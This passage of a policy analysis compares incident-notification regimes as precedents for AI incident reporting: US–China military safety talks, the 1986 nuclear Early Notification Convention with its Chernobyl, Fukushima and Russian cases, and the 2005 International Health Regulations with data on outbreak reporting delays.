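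Freeman and McFarland, who both worked on China at the United States Institute of Peace, conclude from these cases that Chinese leaders see safety rules as seatbelts for a speeding driver, because making it less risky for American forces to operate near China will lead to more such operations. China tends to suspend contacts when a crisis begins and negotiate new ones afterwards as part of repairing relations, which makes channels something Beijing can grant or withdraw.

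The geography supports this reading. Safety rules offer China less than they offered the Soviet Union, because their main effect is to protect American surveillance flights off China's coast. International Crisis Group argues that Washington wants predictable seas for its forces, while Beijing avoids giving too much clarity to discourage them from coming. The two governments also disagree about the exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from a coast. American forces treat most of it as international waters, and China claims rights there that go beyond fishing and minerals.

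The United States has also cut off military exchanges at times, according to Doshi (2020), who still considers Beijing the main obstacle. He writes that US inconsistency made it easier to use the relationship as leverage.

Some of the silence may simply have been delay. Freeman and McFarland explain that Chinese officials do not want to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. That could explain much of the silence in 1999 and 2001, but it fits 2023 less well, because the defence ministry gave a political reason for refusing. Winkler adds that the 1972 agreement was between governments, whereas the US–China texts are between ministries. Winkler also says that China's central government has repeatedly ordered the defence ministry to break off contacts it had agreed to.

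Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They argue that the two countries can sustain talks if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see practical or strategic value in them. Their main precedent is the 1998 maritime agreement, which they would adapt for AI.

The agreement's meetings have continued despite interruptions. A year after the Hainan collision, the delegations met for three days in what the US government's Office of International Information Programs (2002) called a professional and cooperative atmosphere. The schedule had already slipped by then, as this was only the third annual meeting in more than four years. The working group set up under the agreement met in Honolulu in April 2024 for the first time since December 2021, according to VOV World's *US, China resume negotiations on operational safety*.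 Xi had agreed to reopen military channels when he met President Biden the previous November. The group met most recently in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May 2026 (CGTN, 2026).

The two readings largely describe different things, crisis calls and scheduled meetings. They conflict over what happens to narrow, regular talks when political relations worsen. China's cancellation of the maritime talks by name in August 2022 counts against Godek and Elmgren, since those talks were about as narrow and regular as such talks get. The next meeting came 28 months after the previous one. The longest delay to the US–Soviet reviews during the Cold War was a six-month one caused by the United States.

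Godek and Elmgren could reply that Beijing no longer saw value in the talks in 2022 but did again by 2024. That explanation would fit any outcome, unless there is some way to tell whether a government values talks other than by whether it attends them.

In November 2024, China refused a meeting of defence ministers because of American arms sales to Taiwan, but the maritime meeting went ahead as planned, according to Nghiên cứu Biển Đông's *US-China Maritime Military Consultative Agreement (MMCA) 2024*. This counts against the reading that Beijing treats all channels as rewards, since it should then have withheld both meetings. But Beijing may have thought arms sales a smaller offence than Pelosi's visit and chosen a smaller punishment, in which case the episode fits either reading.

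China's decision to take the call in autumn 2020 is harder to explain as a reward for good behaviour. Relations were very poor that year, and the United States had closed the Chinese consulate in Houston. China seems to have taken the call because it feared an attack and wanted to know whether one was coming. After the United States shot down the balloon in 2023, by contrast, Austin had little to tell Wei that Beijing needed to know. Freeman and McFarland make the same comparison, and on this point their evidence supports the view that China uses a channel when it expects to gain from it.

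It is much less clear whether the surviving talks make encounters safer. International Crisis Group credits the mechanisms with contributing to stability and notes that there was no major incident between 2001 and 2022. Doshi counts dozens of near misses in the South China Sea over much the same period and finds that three sets of annual talks produced little of substance. If either side changed a habit after the other complained, as the American and Soviet navies did, that would be better evidence of safer encounters than regular meetings are.

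## Chernobyl and the 1986 nuclear notification convention

Unlike navies whose warships collide, countries downwind of a reactor accident may not know about it until the radiation reaches them, and by then they have lost the time they needed to prepare. Governments wrote the Early Notification Convention after the Chernobyl accident, when neighbouring countries got no warning.

### From the explosion to the Soviet statement

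Reactor 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986. On Sunday the authorities evacuated Pripyat, a neighbouring city of 40,000 people, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Chernobyl Timeline*, but they still made no public statement.

According to Kyiv Post, the first worker to arrive at Forsmark, a nuclear plant on Sweden's east coast, set off the radiation alarm just before 7 a.m. on Monday 28 April. This was about 55 hours after the explosion at Chernobyl, allowing for the two-hour time difference that WISE, an anti-nuclear campaign group, gives for 1986.

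The plant's managers suspected their own reactors. After about an hour they raised the alert level and sent everyone except essential staff to an assembly point ten kilometres away. Kyiv Post's *The discovery* puts the number sent away at around 800, while UPI (1986) reported 600 at the time. The national radiation authority learned of the readings at about 10 a.m., and its emergency task force met half an hour later, according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986).

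Other measurements soon showed that Forsmark was not the source. Two members of Sweden's geological survey (SGU) recall in *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident* that they carried a spectrometer onto a roof in central Uppsala. It measured raised radiation that was clearly not natural, and they told the institute that afternoon. Finnish authorities also found raised levels, and in Norway radioactivity was six times the norm, according to a broadcast quoted in RFE/RL's *Chernobyl a radioactive emergency alarm has come from Denmark*. Weather analysis showed that the wind had carried the material from the east. *Nuclear plant safety*, an early account of the Swedish measurements, credits much of the first mapping to air-sampling stations and a laboratory that belonged to Sweden's defence research institute.

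Diplomats pressed Moscow for information. That evening, after a Politburo meeting, Soviet television news carried a terse statement confirming an accident and unspecified damage. The confirmation came almost three days after the explosion and, as CBS News' *Almanac* points out, only after Sweden had announced its readings. The statement told neighbouring countries very little. A Western diplomat told UPI that the plant might merely have been releasing pressure, though he thought it "a big step forward" that the Soviets had said anything.

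Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, did not address the nation about the accident until 14 May, four days after crews had put out the reactor fire. He said that residents had been moved within hours and accused the West of exaggerating.

Because of the delay, Sweden spent the first hours of its emergency looking for a leak at the wrong plant. It then had to restrict grazing to keep radioactive material on the grass out of cows' milk. It could have planned these restrictions sooner if the Soviet government had reported the accident on the Saturday.

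### A treaty in five months

Gorbachev used the same address to propose an international system of prompt warning. Government experts drafted the text in Vienna in July and August, starting from voluntary guidelines the IAEA had issued the year before. The IAEA's General Conference adopted the convention at a special session on 26 September 1986, along with a companion treaty on emergency assistance.

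The Early Notification Convention entered into force a month later, on 27 October, because it needed the consent of only three states. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway had given theirs by signing on the day of adoption, according to the Dutch government's treaty register, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The Soviet Union, whose silence had prompted the treaty, was among the quickest to accept it. It ratified in December 1986, well ahead of the United States (1988), France (1989) and the United Kingdom (1990).

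The convention now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. Four are organisations: the European Atomic Energy Community, the WHO, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Meteorological Organization. The other 132 are states, 31 of which have at least one operating nuclear power plant. North Korea signed the convention in 1986 and declared that it would apply it provisionally, but has never ratified it.

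The drafters could move quickly partly because they left several difficult points unresolved. The convention sets no deadline in hours, does not define how serious a release must be before a state must report it, and does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

### What triggers the duty

The trigger is in Article 1, which the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) reproduces with the rest of the treaty. It has four conditions, and all of them must hold:

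1. An accident involves a facility or activity of a state party, or of people or companies under its jurisdiction or control.
2. The facility or activity is on a list of six: any nuclear reactor "wherever located"; any nuclear fuel cycle facility; any radioactive waste facility; the transport and storage of nuclear fuel or waste; making, using, storing, moving or disposing of radioisotopes for farming, industry, medicine or related research; and radioisotope power sources in space objects.
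3. Radioactive material escapes or is likely to escape.
4. The release has crossed an international border or may cross one, and it could be "of radiological safety significance for another State".

The list does not distinguish between civil and military activities. A reactor "wherever located" can be on a submarine or an army base as well as in a power station. The list omits nuclear weapons. It also omits isotope power sources used on Earth, unless their use counts as industrial or scientific.

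The threshold for notification favours neighbouring states. A state must notify if a release is likely, might cross a border and could be significant for another state, so it cannot justify waiting until it is certain. An event close to a near miss can qualify, provided that a release was likely at some point.

The convention's trigger is vague about severity, since no article sets a dose or a quantity of radioactive material above which a release becomes significant. Sweden's experience in 1986 illustrates the difficulty. The Swedish institute's very tentative estimate of the total dose from Chernobyl, added up over the whole population, was 10,000 person-sieverts. That averages about 1.2 millisieverts for each of some 8.4 million Swedes, close to the yearly dose that international guidance allows a member of the public to receive from nuclear facilities. Officials in Moscow could have considered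 an average of that size negligible, but fallout was much higher in some parts of Sweden, where the authorities had to intervene in farming.

The convention also appoints no one to judge whether an accident is notifiable, and the IAEA has no power to declare that it is. The state where the accident happens has to decide first, because at that moment only that state has the facts. Under Article 6, an affected state can ask for further information or consultations, but only a state that is already "providing information" has a duty to respond, so a government that has reported nothing does not have to answer. The convention has no equivalent of the verification request that the WHO can send about disease.

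Two states objected to this trigger when they joined. Italy declared that states should report every accident, including those with only domestic consequences. Saudi Arabia took the same view and wanted weapons accidents included. Their rule would have removed the need to judge significance, but it would also have produced many more reports that gave other countries nothing to act on.

### What a state must send, and to whom

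Once the trigger applies, Article 2 sets two duties with different timing. The state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the states that are or may be physically affected, giving the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. It must then "promptly" supply any information it has that could help those states limit the harm. Article 2 sets no numerical deadline for either duty. But the duties arise "in the event of" an accident, not on its discovery, which leaves a state less room to choose when they begin.

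The notifying state can inform the affected countries directly or through the IAEA. The IAEA must immediately pass a notification on to all parties, all its members and any other state at risk. It provides the fuller information only on request.

Article 5 lists the contents of that fuller report:

- when, where and what kind of accident happened;
- the facility or activity involved;
- the cause, whether established or only assumed, and how the accident may develop;
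- the general character of the release, including its quantity, composition and height;
- current and forecast weather and water conditions;
- results of environmental monitoring;
- protective measures taken or planned outside the site;
- how the release will probably behave over time.

A state has to provide each item only as far as it has the data, and must send updates at suitable intervals, so it can report before it understands what went wrong. The Soviet television statement of 28 April would have met almost none of these requirements. Most of the listed information helps neighbouring countries decide whether to keep cattle indoors or tell people to stay inside, but very little of it would help an engineer prevent the next accident. The convention is designed to provide warning, and the IAEA's members look for lessons through other meetings and missions.

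Article 7 requires each party to name a contact point that is continuously available, and the IAEA keeps the list. *Early Notification and Assistance Conventions*, by Australia's radiation protection agency (ARPANSA), explains that in practice each country has a competent authority and a warning point that can receive a notification at any hour.

Such a network has to be maintained. A 2013 IAEA report on emergency preparedness describes regular drills in which national contact points must respond within a set time. The agency had run some of these drills only during Vienna office hours, so few countries in distant time zones took part. The simulated accidents had also always been nuclear, so countries without nuclear facilities never practised being the notifying state. The IAEA changed both practices in 2012.

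### Weapons accidents and disputes

The convention covers accidents involving nuclear weapons only through Article 3, under which states "may" notify others of accidents outside Article 1. To fill this gap, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) declared in 1986 that they would report such accidents voluntarily.

Other governments gave these promises different weights. Egypt stated that it read the treaty's scope in light of the five declarations, according to the IAEA's record, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, and Sri Lanka did the same. India called the convention defective because it placed no legal duty on the nuclear-weapon states to report accidents with weapons or weapon tests, but ratified it because of their "solemn assurances", which it considered as valid as other international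 commitments. India's view had some precedent, since the International Court of Justice had held in 1974 that France's public promises to stop atmospheric nuclear tests were legally binding, although France had not called those promises voluntary.

The promises may also be narrower than India's understanding that the five would report all accidents. The British promise, repeated on ratification in 1990, covers an accident to military facilities or equipment that "had or might have the consequences specified" in Article 1. A British government could therefore decide that a weapons accident had no significance abroad and not report it, just as it could with a reactor accident.

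The United States and the Soviet Union already had a firmer duty to notify each other under their 1971 agreement, but it did not cover third countries and addressed the risk of war rather than fallout.

A state that thinks another has broken the convention can ask for consultations. If these do not settle the dispute within a year, Article 11 lets either side take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. It also lets a state opt out of both procedures when it joins, and more than 30 parties have done so, including the United States, Russia, China, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and Ukraine. Of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, only the United Kingdom accepted them. Most of the countries with large nuclear programmes therefore cannot be taken to court under the treaty without their agreement. The convention sets no other penalty, though a state that conceals an accident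 risks its reputation and perhaps a claim under general international law.

### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan's north-east coast and started the largest nuclear accident since Chernobyl. The IAEA (2011) logged its response to the minute. Times here are in UTC, nine hours behind Japan.

The earthquake struck at 05:46. The IAEA learned of it from its own seismic safety centre, which warned at 06:42 that four nuclear plants might be damaged. At 07:21 the duty manager in Vienna first contacted the Japanese nuclear regulator, the country's contact point under the convention. The regulator's first message in the log, at 08:45, mentioned only the Onagawa plant. Its second, at 09:45, added Fukushima Daiichi, four hours after the earthquake and about three after the tsunami had cut off the plant's power. Six minutes before that second message, the IAEA had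 asked weather centres in Tokyo, Beijing and Obninsk, in Russia, to model where a release from Fukushima Daiichi would travel.

The IAEA contacted Japan first, and Japan replied within hours. The IAEA circulated news of the explosion in Unit 1 about three hours after it happened, and of the one in Unit 3 within an hour. By early June, Japan had sent more than 950 messages. This volume of messages did not settle every complaint, however. A week into the accident, the IAEA's director general flew to Tokyo, partly to stress that Japan should supply official information promptly. Prime Minister Naoto Kan promised to make every effort to improve how Japan collected and delivered it.

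None of this reporting took place under the duty to notify. A footnote in the IAEA's report records, without explanation, that Japan provided its information under Article 3, the voluntary clause for accidents outside Article 1. A reactor is the first item on Article 1's list, and radioactive material escaped into the air and the sea, so the only condition open to doubt is whether the release could be significant for another state. The test is whether a release *may* cross a border and *could* matter there. Japan is an island country, and the prevailing winds carried much of the release out over the Pacific. But in the first days, when several reactors were out of control and nobody could predict the outcome, it is hard to see how the test was not met.

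The classification seems to have made little difference to what other countries learned, because the IAEA follows the same emergency arrangements whether or not a state invokes the convention. This also makes it hard to establish how often states have formally invoked it. No public tally seems to exist, and a count of formal invocations would leave out the convention's largest case.

### The portal and the event scale

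IAEA members responded to Fukushima by changing the notification procedures but not the treaty text. An amendment needs the support of two-thirds of all parties and binds only those that accept it, while an operations manual needs no ratification. In 2012 the IAEA issued a new manual with specific time objectives for a first notification and for follow-up reports. The manual gave states a target for notifying "forthwith", as the convention requires, but not a legal deadline.

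The IAEA had also opened a web portal in July 2011, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). Contact points use it to post notifications and request information or help, and it sends alerts by fax, text message and e-mail. It replaced a website built around the two 1986 treaties and accepts reports on a wider range of events. By the time of the IAEA's 2013 report, many more contact points had registered, but 56 member states had no registered user, so some of them would have learned of an accident later than their neighbours.

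Countries also use USIE to post ratings on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Events without safety significance are rated 0. Raters consider the radiation that reached people and the environment, the damage to barriers inside the facility, and how far the layers of protection failed. Under the last criterion, an event that released no radiation can still reach level 3, which makes the scale one of the few international tools that record near misses.

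The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale exists to explain events to the public, and the convention's duty to notify does not depend on it. The country where an event happens assigns the rating and can revise it. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at level 4, then at 5, and raised it to 7, the same as Chernobyl, only on 12 April 2011. If the duty to notify had depended on the final rating, it would have started a month late.

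Voluntary reporting of events below the treaty's threshold has become an accepted part of the system. In April 2012 representatives of 67 states met in Vienna and recognised the importance of sharing information voluntarily on events that may fall short of Article 1. Governments probably have several reasons to do so. The same people use the same portal and forms in both cases, so a voluntary report takes little more effort than an obligatory one. It also spares a government from declaring, in the middle of an emergency, that its accident endangers other countries. Governments that stay silent also face questions from other states. On the day of the Japanese earthquake, the IAEA received its first enquiry from a member state about the safety of Japan's reactors at 08:56, before Japan had mentioned Fukushima Daiichi.

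The habit of reporting under the voluntary clause leaves the meaning of "radiological safety significance" as unclear as it was in 1986. If even Fukushima can be reported that way, later governments can cite the precedent when they prefer not to acknowledge a duty to notify.

### Two Russian cases

Japan wanted help, and television cameras were filming the plant. From late September 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission, but no country had appealed for help and there was no visible accident. The stations found almost none of the other substances that a damaged reactor gives off, so scientists suspected a plant that handles spent fuel. Wind patterns suggested a source in the southern Urals, where Russia operates the Mayak reprocessing complex. In November Russia's weather service published raised readings from the region,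 but the state nuclear company Rosatom denied that any of its facilities had had an accident. A large international group of radiation scientists later judged Mayak the most likely source, but no government has accepted responsibility.

In this case foreign laboratories reported the release first, and the state of origin never did. Whether the duty to notify applied depends almost entirely on the significance of the release. A reprocessing plant is a fuel cycle facility, and the cloud crossed borders, but the levels in Europe were far too low to harm anyone, so a government could argue that it had nothing to notify. But the test covers possible effects, judged from the moment of the release, when nobody can be sure where the wind will take the cloud or how concentrated it will be on arrival. An operator that knew it had lost a large quantity of ruthenium could hardly have ruled out an effect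 on Kazakhstan, whose border is a few hundred kilometres away.

On 8 August 2019 an explosion killed several people at a naval missile test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast. Russia's defence ministry announced the explosion the same day and denied that it had released anything harmful, while the nearby city of Severodvinsk reported a brief rise in radiation. Two days later Rosatom acknowledged that five of its staff had died while working on an isotope power source. American officials later said that a nuclear reaction had occurred during the recovery of a nuclear-powered missile from the sea.

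Whether the convention covers the accident depends on which of the two accounts is right. The convention covers reactors wherever they are, including on a missile. It probably does not cover an isotope source on a missile, because it mentions power from radioisotopes only for space objects. Even for a reactor, the release would have to be potentially significant for another country, and no country reported dangerous levels. Russia could thus comply with the convention's wording while other governments guessed at what had exploded. The Soviet pledge of 1986 on accidents outside Article 1 would not have helped them much either, since it also concerned accidents with possible consequences across borders.

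### Nuclear sites in a war

The war in Ukraine reversed the usual incentives. Russian forces seized the Chernobyl site on 24 February 2022 and the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, Europe's largest, on 4 March. Ukraine informed the IAEA within hours each time. A government whose plants are under attack has a strong reason to publicize it, because publicity brings sympathy and puts pressure on the attacker. In the earlier model's terms, the cost of disclosure, C, was small or even negative.

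The treaty probably did not require these reports. The fighting has repeatedly cut the power that Zaporizhzhia needs for cooling, but it has not caused a significant release, and a loss of power with working backup generators may not make one "likely". The convention also does not define "accident", and an attack is not an accident in the ordinary sense. More fundamentally, it is unclear who would have to notify. Article 1 refers to facilities under a party's "jurisdiction or control". Ukraine has jurisdiction over Zaporizhzhia under international law, and Russia has controlled it since March 2022. The wording could bind both, which would be the safest reading for the neighbours. It could also give each a reason to leave the matter to the other, or to send reports that contradict the other's.

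Other governments have prepared for that possibility. Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a separate treaty on nuclear power plant safety, recalled the Early Notification Convention when they discussed Ukraine. According to *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*, some were reviewing their emergency plans, focusing on cross-border effects, and some were monitoring the situation themselves.

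### Can monitors abroad replace a duty?

Critics of the convention object that the state of origin decides whether its own accident counts. The text supports this objection, and so does practice. Japan treated reporting a level 7 accident as voluntary, and nobody overruled it. Defenders can answer that this discretion matters less than it seems, because radioactive material crosses borders and foreign instruments will detect it. A government that expects this has little to gain by not reporting.

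Chernobyl is the best evidence for this reply. The Soviet Union admitted the accident on the same day that Sweden detected it, with no treaty in force. Monitoring has improved since then. During the Fukushima accident, 37 countries other than Japan sent measurements to the IAEA, which also received data from the worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear tests. The convention's drafters also saw the use of independent measurement, and Article 8 requires the IAEA, on request, to study a radiation monitoring system for a country that has no nuclear activities of its own and borders a nuclear state outside the convention.

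But detecting a release does not guarantee that the state responsible will admit it. Foreign laboratories were certain of the release behind the ruthenium cloud and still did not get an explanation. The chance of discovery, q, was close to 1 for the cloud but much lower for the accident that caused it, and the loss, L, from a suspicion that others could not prove was evidently bearable. Monitoring stations can also stop transmitting, as several Russian stations in the test-monitoring network did after the Nyonoksa explosion. When asked about them, Russia replied that sharing the data was voluntary.

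The reply also leaves out timing. A filter in Sweden can detect a release only after it reaches Sweden. A warning would have been most useful in the 55 hours between the explosion and the alarm at Forsmark, and better instruments would have saved only part of that time. A neighbour close to the plant would have even less time to respond.

Article 1 covers releases that are likely but have not yet happened. A warning is most valuable at this stage, but foreign monitors have nothing to measure, so neighbouring states depend entirely on the honesty of the state that runs the plant. Monitoring works as a check on governments because radioactive particles drift across borders and have a recognisable composition, whereas an AI incident may leave no comparable trace. Even for nuclear accidents, monitoring gives a state more reason to admit a release that has already happened than to report one that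 its engineers still hope to prevent.

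## The International Health Regulations of 2005 and their first decade

Instruments in other countries can detect fallout, but a traveller who still feels well can carry an infection across a border, and doctors may need weeks to recognise it. Governments therefore depend heavily on the country where an outbreak starts to tell them about it early. The International Health Regulations of 2005 (IHR) did not end that dependence, but they allowed the World Health Organization to use information from other sources and to demand an answer from the government concerned. The Early Notification Convention gives no international organisation that power.

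### Rules for a short list of diseases

Governments first discussed a duty to report disease at a conference in Vienna in 1874, and the first such duty came into force after a conference in Dresden in 1893. *The Multilevel Dimension of Rules-Based Disease Surveillance beyond the State* (Villarreal, 2022) traces this duty through the WHO's rules. Under the International Sanitary Regulations of 1951, a government had 24 hours to notify the WHO after learning of an area infected with plague, cholera, yellow fever, smallpox, typhus or relapsing fever. The International Health Regulations of 1969 replaced the 1951 rules, and the list of diseases eventually shrank to cholera, plague and yellow fever. The WHO published the notifications in a periodical that named each reporting country.

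*Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* explains that these rules rested on a bargain, which the legal scholar David Fidler calls the "classical regime", in which states would report disease and other states would in return limit health measures that harmed trade. Neither half of the bargain held. Frightened governments imposed bans when they heard of an outbreak, as Peru's neighbours did in 1991, and governments that expected bans had good reason not to report outbreaks. Villarreal knows of only one formal dispute under the WHO's health rules, recorded in 1971, in which a state complained of excessive restrictions.

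The WHO could do little when a government did not report an outbreak. Even if it knew of the outbreak, it could not alert its members without that government's consent, according to *Empowered by Information*, a working paper on outbreak reporting (Ge 2025). Governments also had no duty to report new diseases, and Ebola was not on the list of notifiable diseases when it broke out in Zaire in 1995. That outbreak, together with the cholera in Latin America and plague in India in 1994, persuaded the World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member states vote, to order a revision of the regulations in 1995. The revision was still unfinished in 2003.

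### SARS and the revision

On 27 November 2002 the Global Public Health Intelligence Network alerted the WHO to a possible influenza outbreak in southern China. The network, run with Canada's public health agency, scans news media in several languages. In Ge's account, the Chinese government dismissed the WHO's request for information. The WHO asked again on 10 February 2003, after Hong Kong media had reported an epidemic of atypical pneumonia. This time China confirmed the outbreak but insisted that it was under control.

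China's report the next day listed 300 cases and five deaths. Later that month an infected doctor travelled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong and passed the disease to international travellers. It reached 29 countries, infected more than 8,000 people and cost the world economy an estimated $30–100 billion, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags in Global Outbreak*.

China had not broken its duty to notify the WHO, because that duty covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, not SARS. The WHO went beyond its powers when it issued its first global alert on 12 March 2003 and later gave travel advice without waiting for the affected government to agree. The 2005 revision authorised much of what the WHO had done.

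Negotiations on the revision began in 2004. States agreed early that they should report more, but they disagreed about letting the WHO publish information because they feared the economic consequences. As a compromise, the WHO has to consult the government concerned before publishing. States approved the text in May 2005, and it took effect on 15 June 2007.

The IHR bind every WHO member that does not opt out in time, so they could take effect without national ratifications. They bind 196 states, including all 194 WHO members, according to the WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)*.

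### The Annex 2 test

Each country names a National IHR Focal Point, a contact point that must be reachable at all times. Countries should assess an event within 48 hours using the decision test in Annex 2, according to the WHO's *Reporting events*, and must notify the WHO within 24 hours if the test requires it.

Some diseases bypass the questions in the test. A single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus or human influenza of a new subtype is enough. A case of cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever or a viral haemorrhagic fever such as Ebola does not require notification by itself, but the state must put the event through the questions. It must do the same with any other event that could be of international concern, including a chemical or radiological one. The questions are:

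1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Two "yes" answers oblige the state to notify. A state in doubt can consult the WHO informally under Article 8.

Because two "yes" answers are enough, a serious and unexpected outbreak qualifies even if nobody expects it to spread abroad. The fourth question is the oddest because the bans a government expects as a penalty for reporting count as a reason to report. A government that is considering silence because it fears bans therefore already has one of the two "yes" answers.

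The IHR also define an event to include an occurrence that only creates a potential for disease. The duty to notify therefore covers some near misses, which could include a laboratory leak that infects nobody.

The state has to report events that *may* be a public health emergency of international concern. The regulations define such an emergency as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. The WHO Director-General decides whether one exists after hearing a committee of experts, at least one of them nominated by the affected country. A health ministry can therefore notify WHO without declaring its own emergency a danger to others, unlike a government that invokes the nuclear convention.

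After the first notice, the state must keep sending details such as laboratory results, case definitions, the source of the risk and the numbers of cases and deaths.

### Unofficial reports and verification requests

Article 9 lets the WHO take account of reports from sources other than the affected government, such as newspapers, doctors, aid groups or other states. It also requires a state, as far as practicable, to tell the WHO within 24 hours when it finds evidence, such as an infected traveller, of a risk abroad that may spread disease internationally. A country that imports a case can therefore alert the WHO to a risk in the country the case came from.

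Under Article 10, the WHO must ask the government to verify such reports before passing them on. The government has 24 hours to send an initial reply or acknowledgement and whatever information it has on the state of the event. The WHO then offers to help assess the risk. If the government refuses, the WHO may share what it knows with other states "when justified by the magnitude of the public health risk".

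Villarreal describes the power in Article 10 as one to share information publicly, but the article refers only to sharing it with other states. According to *Global public health intelligence*, the WHO posts confidential assessments on a closed website for focal points, which is also open to authorised staff and selected intergovernmental organisations. It publishes *Disease Outbreak News* for everyone.

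Some of the systems for finding unofficial reports predate the 2005 regulations. In 2004 the WHO's Western Pacific office began what it called rumour surveillance, with Japanese funding and one officer who scanned the media every day. The regulations made the practice more systematic, according to *Regional event-based surveillance in WHO's Western Pacific Region*.

### An invented outbreak

Suppose a dock worker in a port city falls ill on 1 March with a high fever and failing kidneys. By 13 March the local hospital has nine such patients, two of them nurses. Three have died, and the doctors cannot identify the cause. The hospital's report reaches the national health ministry at noon on 14 March.

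The ministry should finish its assessment by noon on 16 March. Three deaths among nine patients, with hospital staff infected, make the effect on public health serious, and an unidentified disease is unexpected. Those two "yes" answers are enough to require notification, even though nobody yet knows how the disease spreads or what other countries will do. If the ministry finishes its assessment right at the deadline, it must notify the WHO by noon on 17 March.

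The notification comes 16 days after the first patient fell ill, and the country has met its deadlines. The 24 hours run from the assessment, not from the first case, so if the hospital had taken another month to report the cases, the notification could have come a month later and still been on time. Villarreal points out that it would be hard to prove when officials "assessed" an event. The 2024 amendments kept this starting point, according to the text published by the Council of the European Union.

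Now suppose the ministry wants to avoid a report and decides that it cannot assess anything until a foreign laboratory has tested the samples. On 15 March a local newspaper writes about the nurses. The WHO finds the article and sends a verification request at 9 a.m. on 16 March, so the government owes a first reply by 9 a.m. the next day. This deadline is much harder to evade because it runs from a dated WHO message, and neither side can dispute when it started. But it exists only because a journalist heard about the nurses and could print the story.

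### How fast news travelled

Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, measured delays for 347 outbreaks that had appeared in *Disease Outbreak News*. The median time from the start of an outbreak was 20 days to discovery, 32 days to the first public communication and 49 days to the WHO's own report. Regions differed widely:

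| WHO region | Median days to discovery | Median days to public communication |
|---|---|---|
| Western Pacific | 5 | 19 |
| South-East Asia | 13 | 15 |
| Americas | 18 | 23 |
| Europe | 20 | 31 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 26 | 39 |
| Africa | 27 | 43 |

Outbreaks were discovered faster after the IHR took effect in June 2007. The hazard ratio was 1.84, which means that an outbreak still undiscovered on a given day was 84% more likely to be discovered that day than before the change. Kluberg and colleagues incorrectly call this an 84% reduction in delay. For public communication the ratio was only 1.18, and the data are compatible with no change. But the number of outbreaks that took more than 117 days to become public fell from an average of 2.4 a year before 2007 to 0.75 a year afterwards.

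These results don't clearly show that the new duty to notify made a difference. Countries got better at finding outbreaks, but the evidence that news of them came out sooner is much weaker. The timing doesn't fit well either, because when Kluberg and colleagues repeated the comparison with other years as the dividing line, the improvement in discovery was largest for 2005, two years before the rules were in force. SARS and the spread of the internet could explain that improvement just as well as the rules could. The sample also includes only outbreaks that the WHO eventually listed, so it leaves out any that a government managed to hide.

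Where health systems are weakest, most of the delay in reporting an outbreak falls outside the 24-hour deadline. *Detection of infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010* found a median of 29 days from onset to detection in the 16 outbreaks with usable dates. Another 7 days passed between detection and investigation. The IHR require every state to build the capacity to detect and assess events, but by the end of 2015, 127 of 192 countries had not met all the requirements.

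### Who told the WHO first

In 2016, the WHO first learned of most events in the Americas and Europe from national focal points (WHO, 2017). In Africa, it relied on its own routine intelligence work. The WHO (2020) could not estimate how much the African focal points contributed, because information from the region came mainly through its country offices.

The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which is also the WHO's office for the Americas, reported on 60 events (PAHO, 2021). National authorities were the first source for 40 of them and the media for 12. PAHO requested and obtained verification for eight of the 12 media reports. The median wait for verification was a day and a half, and the longest was 28 days.

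Unofficial channels also published outbreak news somewhat sooner than the WHO. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* compared 322 WHO reports from 2003 to July 2009 with those on ProMED-mail, an e-mail service on which experts review outbreak news. ProMED-mail reported 4.1 days earlier on average, but individual cases ranged from 54 days earlier to 37 days later. Part of the average lead may be the time the WHO took to publish, since a government could have told the WHO in confidence days earlier.

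Compliance with the 24-hour reply deadline was uneven. In 2019 the WHO received 88% of replies to its verification requests on time from Europe but only 43% from the Americas. The WHO report that gives these figures acknowledges that there is no effective means of enforcement.

Late replies were much more common than no reply. The WHO labels an event "unverifiable" when, despite every effort to obtain it, national authorities supply no information that would confirm the event. It gave this label to 341 of the 6,859 events in its log between 2001 and 2019 (about 5%), and to seven of 500 in 2019. The true share is probably higher, because the African office does not log all its requests. Governments can also reply promptly but give false information.

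The same log supports the rule that the WHO must check with a country before telling others about a suspected event there. Almost a quarter of the events turned out to be no outbreak or to carry no international risk. If the WHO had circulated every rumour immediately, some countries would have faced bans over diseases they did not have.

### Did the power to publish change behaviour?

Ge built a model of how the WHO's new power might work. Suppose that an outbreak is certainly severe and does damage of 1 to the country where it starts. Other countries can send aid *m*, which reduces the damage, and impose bans *b*, which add to it. Their best choices are

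m = (1 + α)/γ and b = (1 − α)/λ.

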